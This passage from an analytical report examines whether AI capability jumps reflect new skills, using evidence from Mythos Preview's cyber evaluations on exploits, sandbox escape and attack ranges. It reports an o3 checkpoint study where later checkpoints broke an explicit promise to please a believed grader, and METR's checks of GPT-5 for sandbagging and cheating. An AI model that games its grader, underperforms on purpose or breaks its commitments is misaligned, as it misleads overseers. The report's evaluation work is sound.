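| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 19% → 87% | 96% → 99% |

In the second row, all three models performed both operations almost perfectly, but none solved a single test problem in 64 attempts. Two of them then learned nothing from reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the usual explanation that when every attempt at a problem fails, training has no success to reinforce. A few examples combining the two operations were enough for reinforcement learning to start working.

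Gemma was different because it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. At that rate, a test of 150 problems would show no successes 64 percent of the time, so Qu's zero for Gemma was unsurprising. The problem is worse with longer training runs. Yuan and colleagues' training set for pairs has 50,000 problems, and sixteen attempts at each would total 800,000. A skill that appears once in 10,000 attempts would show up about 80 times during such training, but an evaluator who made 1,000 attempts would miss it 90 percent of the time. A skill that seems new after a long training run may therefore have been present but rare beforehand, and only the developer had sampled enough to find it.

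Qu also found that testing skills separately can miss one that a model has. Some models had learned the second operation only from 300 combined examples. They failed almost every separate test of it but used it correctly in some complete solutions, and reinforcement learning raised their success on whole problems from below 1 percent to between 17 and 40 percent.

These experiments used small models and mostly artificial tasks. Developers of frontier models also mix reinforcement learning with distillation and other methods, which makes it harder to identify what each method contributes.

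### Habits that make reinforcement learning work

Two models can have the same score before reinforcement learning and very different scores after it. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B identical training on Countdown. Both started low, but Qwen reached about 60 percent and Llama only about 30.

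Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' written reasoning: checking results, backtracking from a failing approach, setting subgoals, and working backward from the target. Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama before reinforcement learning. When the researchers first trained Llama on examples of these habits, it matched or exceeded Qwen after the same reinforcement learning. Examples with wrong final answers worked just as well, as long as they showed the habits. Examples that replaced the reasoning with meaningless text of the same length left Llama at roughly 30 to 35 percent, so the extra text alone did not help.

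These habits can help a lineage analysis distinguish between two older models that both score near zero. If one of them notices its mistakes and tries another approach, it is probably the better candidate for a large gain from reinforcement learning. Gandhi and colleagues call the habits necessary for this kind of improvement, but their evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because Llama improved somewhat without them and the comparison covers two small models and one game.

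### Predicting a jump by fine-tuning earlier models

Before most of this work, Snell, Wallace and colleagues found a way to use weak models to forecast a jump in the abilities of stronger ones (*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, 2024). They used checkpoints of three OpenLLaMA models, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and measured each checkpoint's general ability by its pretraining loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better).

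When they fine-tuned the checkpoints on a task, the jump in performance appeared in weaker models than it did with prompting alone. More fine-tuning data moved it to weaker models still. The forecast reverses this:

1. Fine-tune weak checkpoints on different amounts of task data.
2. For each amount *D*, find the loss *E* at which performance starts to rise above chance.
3. Fit the curve *E* = *k*(log *D*)^*α* + *C*, where *k*, *α* and *C* are numbers estimated from the data.
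4. Extend the curve down to the few examples that fit in a prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning.

Suppose performance starts to rise at a loss of 2.1 with 2,000 examples, 2.0 with 500 and 1.9 with 125. Each fourfold cut in data lowers that loss by 0.1. Two more cuts bring the data down to about eight examples, so models should begin to succeed with prompting alone at a loss of about 1.7.

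On four standard benchmarks, the predictions came within 0.1 of the true loss, or about 10 percent in perplexity. In some cases they worked even when the jump required four times the training compute of the strongest model in the fit. But Snell and colleagues chose benchmarks on which larger models had already made the jump. The curve also describes gains from the first stage of training, so it can't be used to forecast what a new round of reinforcement learning will add.

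The method also works without settling whether fine-tuning teaches a skill or brings it out, because the forecast requires only a regular relationship between the amount of data and the point where performance rises. For dangerous tasks, the main obstacle is probably collecting the data, since the evaluator would need hundreds of good examples of the capability.

### Comparing stages of one training run

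Researchers with access to intermediate versions of a model have to guess much less. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compared checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The team came from Apollo Research and OpenAI, and outsiders can't normally obtain such checkpoints.

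The researchers measured how strongly each checkpoint followed what it believed its grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs, would reward. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, while the other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

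| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference between these checkpoints is one of disposition rather than skill, since both were able to break the promise but the later one's choice depended much more on what it believed about the grader. Comparing checkpoints in this way would also work for skills. Because both come from the same run, a large difference between them points to the training in between, whereas two released models may differ in their base model, data and post-training. Component and hand-off tests at each stage would show whether a missing component appeared or the existing ones started to work together.

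The o3 result also suggests that a checkpoint may score higher without having gained the skill being tested, because it has become better at working out what the grader rewards. Reading some of the successful attempts at each stage would help to catch this.

### A decision rule

The evaluator should test the base model on the whole task and on each part, using the best available elicitation, and then repeat the tests after post-training. The table shows which results support each verdict.

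| Verdict | Base model, whole task | Base model, separate parts | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same skill, more reliable | A few genuine successes in many attempts | Performs all the required parts | Large gain on one attempt, small gain or none at large *k* |
| New combination | No successes at the largest affordable *k* | Performs every part when given the right inputs | Completes the whole task, with little change in the parts |
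| New skill | No successes at the largest affordable *k* | Fails a required part, even with more attempts and brief fine-tuning | Performs that part and the whole task |

Suppose a base model tries a four-step attack on a cyber range 1,000 times, and after reinforcement learning it succeeds in 62 of 100 runs. If the base model succeeded 12 times by sound methods, training made an existing capability more reliable. If the base model never succeeded, but its success rates on the four steps tested separately multiply to 67 percent, training added the ability to combine the steps, because the trained model's 62 percent is close to that product. If the base model failed the second step in all 300 separate attempts and the trained model completes it 90 percent of the time, the evidence favours a new skill.

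"New skill" is the hardest verdict to support because it requires showing that the skill was absent before post-training. A model with a true success rate of 0.3 percent can still fail a thousand times in a row, and separate tests can miss a part that is present in whole solutions, as happened with Qu's models. If a base model completes the whole task but fails a supposedly required part, none of the three verdicts fits, and the evaluator should first suspect the test or the list of parts.

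Whether a capability looks rare or absent also depends on how many attempts the base model had, so the verdict should state that number. UK AISI reported an average cost of $10 per run for long hacking tasks. At that rate, a capability that appears once in 100,000 attempts would cost about $1 million per success. Few attackers would pay that, but a developer's next training run might produce a model that shows the same capability routinely.

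## A worked case: what earlier models could do before Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was much better than earlier models at finding software vulnerabilities and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and open-source projects through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. Critics replied within days that small, cheap models could already do much of the same analysis.

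Both sides published evidence about earlier models, but often about different parts of the work. Five parts matter for a lineage analysis:

1. Choosing where to look in a large body of code.
2. Spotting a flaw in the chosen code.
3. Rejecting false alarms.
4. Building a working exploit, which uses the flaw to make the software do something it should prevent.
5. Chaining many steps into an attack on a whole network.

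Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, the best-known critique, has nearly the same list, with writing repairs in place of chaining steps.

### Spotting a flaw in code that someone has picked out

Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, a startup whose AI system finds and repairs vulnerabilities using models from several developers. He argues that the system around a model matters more than the model, which is also an argument for buying from a company like AISLE.

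The main test used one of the most prominent examples in Anthropic's announcement, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Fort gave eight small or cheap models the function that contained the flaw, with some notes on where the function's data came from. Each model found the flaw in a single answer, without tools. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

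The same models did much worse on a subtler flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. Only one explained it fully, and another, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw's severity correctly, called the OpenBSD code robust. Evaluators should therefore be wary of treating "spotting a flaw" as one skill that a model either has or lacks.

The models received the right function, often with a hint about what to consider, so Fort calls their results an upper bound on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous search. Fort also notes that none of them could run code or try again. He accepts that Mythos Preview is almost certainly very capable, and disputes only how exclusive its abilities are.

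Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a wider test of the same two flaws. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning tools, ran five models eight times each with a plain request to find the vulnerability, giving them either the whole file or only the flawed function. The table shows how many of the eight runs identified the right flaw, at least partly, as the main finding. It omits DeepSeek R1 because Semgrep's text and score tables are inconsistent about that model.

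| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, one function | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, one function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

These models succeeded in 55 of 64 runs when given the function and 3 of 64 when given the whole file. Opus 4.6 named the right FreeBSD function in seven whole-file runs, but only after reporting something else. Fort's result for the FreeBSD flaw therefore holds with less help in the prompt, as long as somebody has already found the right function.

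Semgrep concluded that discovery is far harder than verification. That seems right, but Semgrep did not test Mythos Preview, so the results don't show that it would have done better. Anthropic had let Mythos Preview run the software and check its guesses, while Semgrep's models only answered a prompt.

### Choosing where to look

Anthropic's scaffold did part of this work for the model. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, explain that they first asked the model to rate every file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. They then started a separate agent on each file, beginning with the highest-rated ones. For OpenBSD they made about a thousand runs for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the subtle flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that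 would be. (The other runs also found several dozen further problems.)

An attacker or defender can scan every file instead of choosing where to look. In *System Over Model*, Fort tested this with a simple scanner that feeds each file to a cheap model. One call describes the file, another looks for flaws, and several rounds of review then try to reject the findings. Fort ran it on the FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. Hundreds of findings survived the review. Fort examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants. Several were real bugs, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one. All of the weekend's experiments cost less than $100.

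This is good evidence that a model can find real flaws without being told which function to read, but weaker evidence about the flaws in Anthropic's announcement. Fort had tuned the prompts for the same broad class of flaw, and says the scanner would probably miss many of the more complex flaws AISLE has found with its full system.

The scanner results also show how much elicitation matters here. When given the whole file, GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in 3 of 3 runs with Fort's scanner, but in 2 of 8 with Semgrep's plain prompt. If the setup made no difference, a gap at least this large in the scanner's favour would occur about 6 percent of the time.

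Neither experiment measures how well a model chooses files. To measure that, an evaluator could ask Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to rate the same files, then compare how high each ranked those with known flaws. Anthropic has not published such a comparison.

### Finding more flaws, or just searching more

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations had disclosed. The number rated high or critical was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But the organisations had started searching much harder, and Anthropic's credits paid for much of the work. A company that finds 3.6 times as many flaws when it spends four times as much on searching may not have needed a better model.

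The closest thing to an equal comparison comes from Anthropic, where Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source software. They graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases and tier 2 in about 100. Mythos Preview had 595 crashes at those two tiers, which is between two and four times as many as either earlier model, depending on whether their tier 1 counts include the tier 2 crashes.

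However, the same number of runs can cost more with one model than with another. Fort guessed that Mythos Preview would cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6. If that were right and the models used similar numbers of tokens, five runs of Opus 4.6 would cost about the same as one of Mythos Preview. Those five runs might find as many flaws as the one if the extra runs kept turning up new ones. Epoch AI concluded that it was unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

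The data-transfer program curl, which runs on billions of devices, was an especially hard test for the model because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in it over the previous eight to ten months. According to daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), on the blog of curl's lead developer, someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned the code and sent a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team judged one to be a real, low-severity vulnerability, three to be false positives and one to be an ordinary bug. Epoch AI counts all but the real vulnerability as false positives. The developer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

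Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier AIs had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview would have found. That may be true, but curl still had flaws to find. Halfway to its next release, the project had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication, while outside researchers were using AI extensively. Some of the eleven that Mythos Preview didn't find were probably in the code it had scanned. One scan is a small amount of elicitation, so the single finding is weak evidence about the most the model could do.

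### Rejecting false alarms

Two days after Fort's first article, a reader pointed out that one of the small models also reported a vulnerability in the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. Fort then gave both versions to six models, three times each. They flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs and wrongly flagged the repaired version in 12.

A false-alarm rate that high would make the models almost useless for searching. Suppose one function in 1,000 has a flaw. A model that catches every flaw and also flags two-thirds of the sound functions would produce

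- 1 correct report, and
- 999 × 12/18 = 666 false ones.

About one report in 670 would be right. The perfect detection rate hardly helps, because nearly all the functions are sound.

The real figure could be much better or somewhat worse. A repaired function looks almost exactly like the flawed one, so it is probably harder to recognize as safe than ordinary code. The average also combines very different results from different models. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model, was right about the repaired version all three times, while three other models were wrong all three times. But three correct answers are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 63 percent.

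Another of Fort's tests gave a different ranking. More than 25 models assessed a short program that seems open to a well-known attack but is safe. GPT-OSS-120b called it vulnerable, but the smaller GPT-OSS-20b, which had wrongly flagged the repaired function every time, got it right. Most of the Claude models released before Opus 4.6 failed. An evaluator who used only one of these tests would have credited the wrong model with the skill.

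Scaffolds can supply much of what the models lack. With the review rounds in Fort's scanner, six models found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the repaired file in only 1 of 18. At those rates, if one file in 1,000 were flawed, about one report in 78 would be correct. Only three models took both this test and the earlier one. Their false alarms fell from 4 in 9 runs to 1 in 9, but they missed the flaw in 3 of 9 runs, whereas they had missed it in none before.

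An even better check exists for flaws that corrupt a program's memory. Standard software can detect the error as the program runs, so confirming a report doesn't depend on the model's own judgment. Anthropic sent 112 reports from Opus 4.6 to the makers of the Firefox browser, and every one was genuine. With the right tools, then, a model from before Mythos Preview already had a false-alarm rate of at most about 3 percent for this class of flaw. No such check exists for mistakes in a program's logic, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person.

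Mythos Preview may well be better at rejecting false alarms without such help. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in discovery comes mostly from this and from judging which flaws matter. Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner, reported few false positives, and the curl developer found barely any among the roughly twenty lesser bugs in the scan. In Anthropic's own check of 198 reports, human experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the model 89 percent of the time. But nobody has published the same figures for Opus 4.6 on the same code.

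This skill also overlaps with building exploits. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms partly because it can build an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. If so, a gain in building exploits could also show up as a gain in telling real flaws from false alarms.

### Building a working exploit

The evidence for a large advance is strongest in exploit development. Carlini and colleagues reported that Opus 4.6 almost never succeeded in developing exploits on its own. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later added results from two academic benchmarks. In all three tests below, the models received known flaws and had to exploit them.

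| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, several hundred attempts | 2 working exploits | 181 |
| ExploitGym, 898 flaws, two hours each | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench, 41 flaws in a browser component | 0 | 21 |

Anthropic ran these models itself, though ExploitBench's developers verified the results on their benchmark. The Firefox and ExploitGym tests left out or switched off some of the defences that real software has.

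The small numbers in the middle column, 15 successes on ExploitGym and two on Firefox, show that earlier models could build exploits. Opus 4.6 could do it when the target was easy enough, but very unreliably. Carlini and colleagues also mention that an outside company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw with human guidance. Mythos Preview did it without guidance, so in that case the earlier model lacked something that a person could supply.

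ExploitBench measures exploit building in more detail by splitting it into 16 capabilities, grouped in five tiers, and checking each one automatically. All the models tested could trigger the flaws. Only models since Opus 4.6 made any progress toward controlling the program inside its sandbox, a compartment meant to contain the damage. Mythos Preview alone could reliably escape the sandbox, which it did for more than half of the flaws.

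Escaping the sandbox was new for models in the common scaffold. Each model had six attempts at each of the 41 flaws, three with the standard setup and three with extra prompts to use its time well. Attempts at the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together, so it is safer to count 41 results than 246. A model that failed on all 41 might still be able to fully exploit up to 7 percent of such flaws. Another system on the public leaderboard fully exploited 2 of the 41 (5 percent) using its developer's private scaffold, so some other models may also have been capable of it with better support.

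Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, into a single index of cyber ability. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. If the trend had held, a model this strong would have arrived around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the index is better evidence that both models beat the trend than of exactly how far apart they are. The index also can't identify a new skill, since better reliability at old skills would raise it too.

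### Chaining steps across a network

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results on The Last Ones, the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6 under the same limit of 100 million tokens.

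The product rule offers a way to check whether these numbers fit together. If a model has the same chance *p* of success at every step, it completes a share *p*^32 of its runs. If it also stops at its first failure, then

average steps = *p*(1 − *p*^32) / (1 − *p*)

A completion rate of 30 percent means that *p* is about 96.3 percent, which predicts an average of about 18 steps. The actual average was 22. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps each, more than the 12 that the constant rate predicts.

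With only ten runs, the average has a standard error of nearly 4 steps, so chance could easily explain this. But other models show the same pattern. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation from July, adds results for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and for the strongest American models of the time. The third column below shows the completion rate we would expect from each average if *p* were constant.

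| Model | Average steps | Predicted completions | Actual completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first test | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |
| Strongest American models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 80% | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

In every row, the models finished less often than you would expect from their average. The most likely reason is that the later steps are harder, which fits AISI's estimate that the last ten steps take a human expert more than half the total time. Accumulated errors could have the same effect, and so could the token limit, since Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached 100 million tokens.

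If one late step stopped Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview may have gained a single skill. If Opus 4.6 ran out of tokens or lost track of its work, it may already have had all the component skills. A hand-off test that started Opus 4.6 at step 17 would help distinguish between these explanations, but AISI has not published one.

Results for open-weight models suggest that the ability to chain skills can lag behind the skills themselves. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on cyber ranges. It was therefore about four months behind the closed models on separate skills and nearly seven months behind on long attacks. AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it has few ranges to test on.

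Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once, although it failed to build a complete exploit for any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. The ability to build exploits of that difficulty is therefore not a strict precursor to completing this range. A model can gain one skill without the other, although Anthropic's announcement presented them as a single leap. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a similar split. The model kept track of long attacks much better than GLM-5.2, but on Irregular's hardest tests it did relevant vulnerability research without turning it into a verified result.

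### Two checkpoints with one name

Some of the dispute arose because people were comparing different models that were both called Mythos Preview. Epoch AI distinguishes the "early" version, an internal checkpoint, from the stronger "April" version that Glasswing partners received. Some testers had used the early version, which performed about as well as GPT-5.5, so people who concluded that the two companies' models were equally good were often right about the version they had seen.

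AISI's first test also used an earlier checkpoint. When AISI tested a newer one, the results changed:

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower (industrial control system) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

GPT-5.5 matched the earlier checkpoint on The Last Ones but completed half as many runs as the newer one. This difference could be due to chance. If GPT-5.5 and the newer checkpoint were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better about 18 percent of the time. Cooling Tower and the harder exploit benchmarks provide further evidence of a difference. On older benchmarks, the two models looked equal because both scored close to the maximum.

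A lineage grid should therefore treat each checkpoint as a separate model. Otherwise an evaluator could combine the exploit results from one version with the range results from another, and attribute to one model a set of results that no single checkpoint produced.

### What newer models add

By July, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, as had Kimi K3. Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview. It solved 36.7 percent of CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks, compared with 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview and 16.6 percent for the cheaper Opus 4.8. Other developers caught up quickly, which makes it less likely that Mythos Preview depended on a skill only Anthropic knew how to produce.

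In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported a larger step. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

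The test had important limits. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that no people were defending the network and that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The results therefore give little evidence about whether the models could break into such a network from outside.

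Tests of the component skills make it less certain that a jump from no successes to complete success reflects a new skill. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found much smaller differences between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on single-skill challenges. Scores rose from 94 to 100 percent on simulated network attacks, from 85 to 100 percent on vulnerability research and exploitation, and from 51 to 52 percent on avoiding detection. Under the product rule, better reliability alone could produce most of the jump, since a model with an 85 percent chance of completing each of 20 steps would finish only 4 percent of the time. But the scores of 100 percent may hide a large gain, because they don't measure how well the model would do on harder tasks.

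In Zero Energy, AISI saw models form hypotheses about unfamiliar systems, design experiments to test them, and build their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. This could be a new skill, but the earlier ranges contained planted routes, so models could finish them without doing original research. Mythos Preview's results on The Last Ones therefore can't show whether it had this ability. AISI had not yet published Zero Energy results for any model from another developer.

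### A verdict for each part

The verdicts below describe models available just before April 2026, mainly Opus 4.6. Building exploits has two rows because the evidence differs so much between easier targets and a sandboxed browser component.

| Part | Verdict on earlier models | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to look | Unknown | A comparison of how both models rank the same files |
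| Spotting a flaw in the right function | Already present, at least for simpler flaws | More flaws as subtle as the one in OpenBSD |
| Rejecting false alarms | Present but unreliable without software checks | Both models' error rates on the same sound and flawed code |
| Building exploits for easier targets | Present but unreliable | More attempts with human guidance or better scaffolds |
| Building exploits that escape a sandbox and take full control | New in the common scaffold | One well-documented success by an earlier model |
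| Chaining steps across a network | Present but unreliable | Hand-off tests from the middle of the attack |

The last verdict is the least certain. Opus 4.6 chained 16 steps on average, so it clearly had some of the skill. Its ten failures are also consistent with a completion rate as high as 26 percent. But if Opus 4.6 could not do one of the later steps, the correct verdict for that step would be "new", and more attempts at the whole attack would not have helped.

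## What cannot be inferred when training is undisclosed

Tests can compare the abilities of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but they can't show how Mythos Preview acquired its skills, because very different training histories can produce the same scores. Anthropic keeps the weights and training data of both models secret, so outsiders can't check whether it built one from the other.

### Four histories behind the same scores

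Suppose a developer's old model solves 120 of 200 public problems about exploiting known software flaws, and its new model solves 170. At least four histories fit:

1. The developer continued training the old model, and the new one inherited the skill and became more reliable at it.
2. The developer started again from random weights, and the new model learned the skill afresh from new data.
3. The new model learned from solutions that another company's model had written.
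4. The problems and answers were in the training text, and the new model memorised some of them.

Only the first involves a skill passing from one generation to the next. In the third, any developer that can query the other company's model might get the same skill, even if its own earlier models were weak. In the fourth, the new model may not have improved at all.

| History | 200 fresh problems, equally hard | Weights, compared with the old model's | Answers, compared with other models' | Record that would settle it |
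|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | About 170 solved | Related | Closest to the old model's | The starting checkpoint and its score |
| Learned afresh | About 170 | Unrelated | No unusual match | A log showing a random start |
| Taught by another model | About 170 | Could be either | Unusual match with the teacher's | The teacher's answers in the training data |
| Saw the test | Well below 170 | Could be either | No unusual match | The test in the training data |

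When training a model, a developer might continue from an earlier model's weights, add another model's solutions to the training data, and accidentally include part of the test. An outsider who found evidence of one of these could easily stop looking for the others.

### Secret training data and leaked tests

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured leakage by testing models on roughly 1,200 new problems written in the style of a popular test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old test's text tended to have larger gaps, which points to leakage. The strongest models showed little or no gap, and even the worst affected could solve many of the new problems. Leakage can therefore inflate a model's score, but an inflated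 score doesn't show that the model lacks the skill.

Fresh problems may also be harder, so the evaluator needs to compare the new model with one that can't have seen the original test. Suppose an old model's training ended before anyone published the 200 problems. It solves 60 percent of those and 55 percent of the fresh ones, while the new model solves 85 and 65 percent. Difficulty probably explains 5 points of the new model's 20-point drop, and leakage the other 15. The new model leads by 25 points on the original problems but by 10 on the fresh ones. This kind of subtraction is unreliable on small tests. With 20 problems in each set, a model that was equally good at both would get a result at least as lopsided as 17 against 12 about 8 percent of the time.

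Another test, from *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023), checks whether a model has memorised the order of a benchmark's questions. The evaluator shuffles the questions 99 times and measures the probability the model gives to the published order and to each shuffled one. If the published order is arbitrary and the model hasn't seen the file, that order has a 1 in 100 chance of getting the highest probability. The test needs the model's token probabilities, which many developers of closed models don't fully provide, and it misses leaks in which the questions appeared separately or in another order.

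### Unknown base models and borrowed answers

In May 2024 a student team released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images, and presented it as their own work on top of Meta's Llama 3. The developers of a Chinese model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, then found that Llama3-V could read characters from ancient bamboo slips and made the same mistakes on them as their own model. These developers had collected and labelled the bamboo-slip data themselves and had not published it. Two of the students apologised, and the team took Llama3-V down. The shared ability was unusually clear evidence of a link between the models because it was so rare, and a common skill, such as writing Python, would not have revealed one.

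Distillation, or training on another model's answers, leaves less evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that distillation is generally not a major commercial threat to the company but has implications for national security. Account records can show that someone collected the answers, but not which skills, if any, a later model learned from them.

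A model's claim to be ChatGPT or Claude is weak evidence of distillation, because the web contains a lot of text from both and a model can learn the name there.

### Hidden reasoning, silent updates and withdrawn models

OpenAI has hidden the full reasoning of its reasoning models since o1 in 2024, showing users only a summary. An outsider who sees a correct answer often can't tell whether the model worked it out, remembered it or found a way to cheat. METR had access to GPT-5's reasoning, and according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of that reasoning helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming and caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

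Developers can also change a model without changing its name, as with the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) first reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 98 percent in March 2023 to 2 percent in June. All the numbers in that test were prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor added composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". Neither version could do the task, so GPT-4 had changed its default guess without losing any skill. Evaluators can detect updates by running a fixed set of questions regularly, but they need a balanced set to learn what changed.

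Once a developer withdraws a model, outsiders can't test it with a newer scaffold or a larger token budget. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it was ending access to Codex, a coding model that about a hundred papers had relied on. It later offered access to researchers who applied. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so it can fill in missing results later, but outsiders would still need permission. A lineage grid should mark the cells that outsiders can't retest, so that nobody takes an old score of zero as the best the model could do.

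### Stronger models that were never released

Public releases are also an incomplete record of when skills appeared. Amodei says Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026, and it did not make them generally available until June. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three newer models that Anthropic had not released by November. METR's report calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and their training runs ended in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. METR also had data on an unreleased model from 2022, so the public record has gaps for older models too.

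Missing models can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose a company's internal models succeed at a task 10, 35, 60 and 85 percent of the time, and it releases only the first and last. The public sees one jump of 75 points instead of three equal steps. Anthropic's overall progress was open to a similar misreading. Blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone looking only at released models could argue for a single step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but that the internal models rule this out. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), including unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 times the earlier rate, in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, to METR's figure of 1.9.

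Outsiders can sometimes see that a stronger model exists before anyone can test it. In *AI #192*, the blogger thezvi reports that Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon with the top score on a well-known index while nobody outside Google could use it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Model 2 as well as the released Mythos 5, and lists the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale as one limit of its own argument. An evaluator can learn from such disclosures that the public sequence of models has a gap, and roughly where, but not which component skills the missing model had.

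### What developers disclose

Developers became less open about training in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale for what they publish about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, partly because the index had new questions and new companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data and computing power, which a lineage analysis needs most, were among the subjects the companies disclosed least about.

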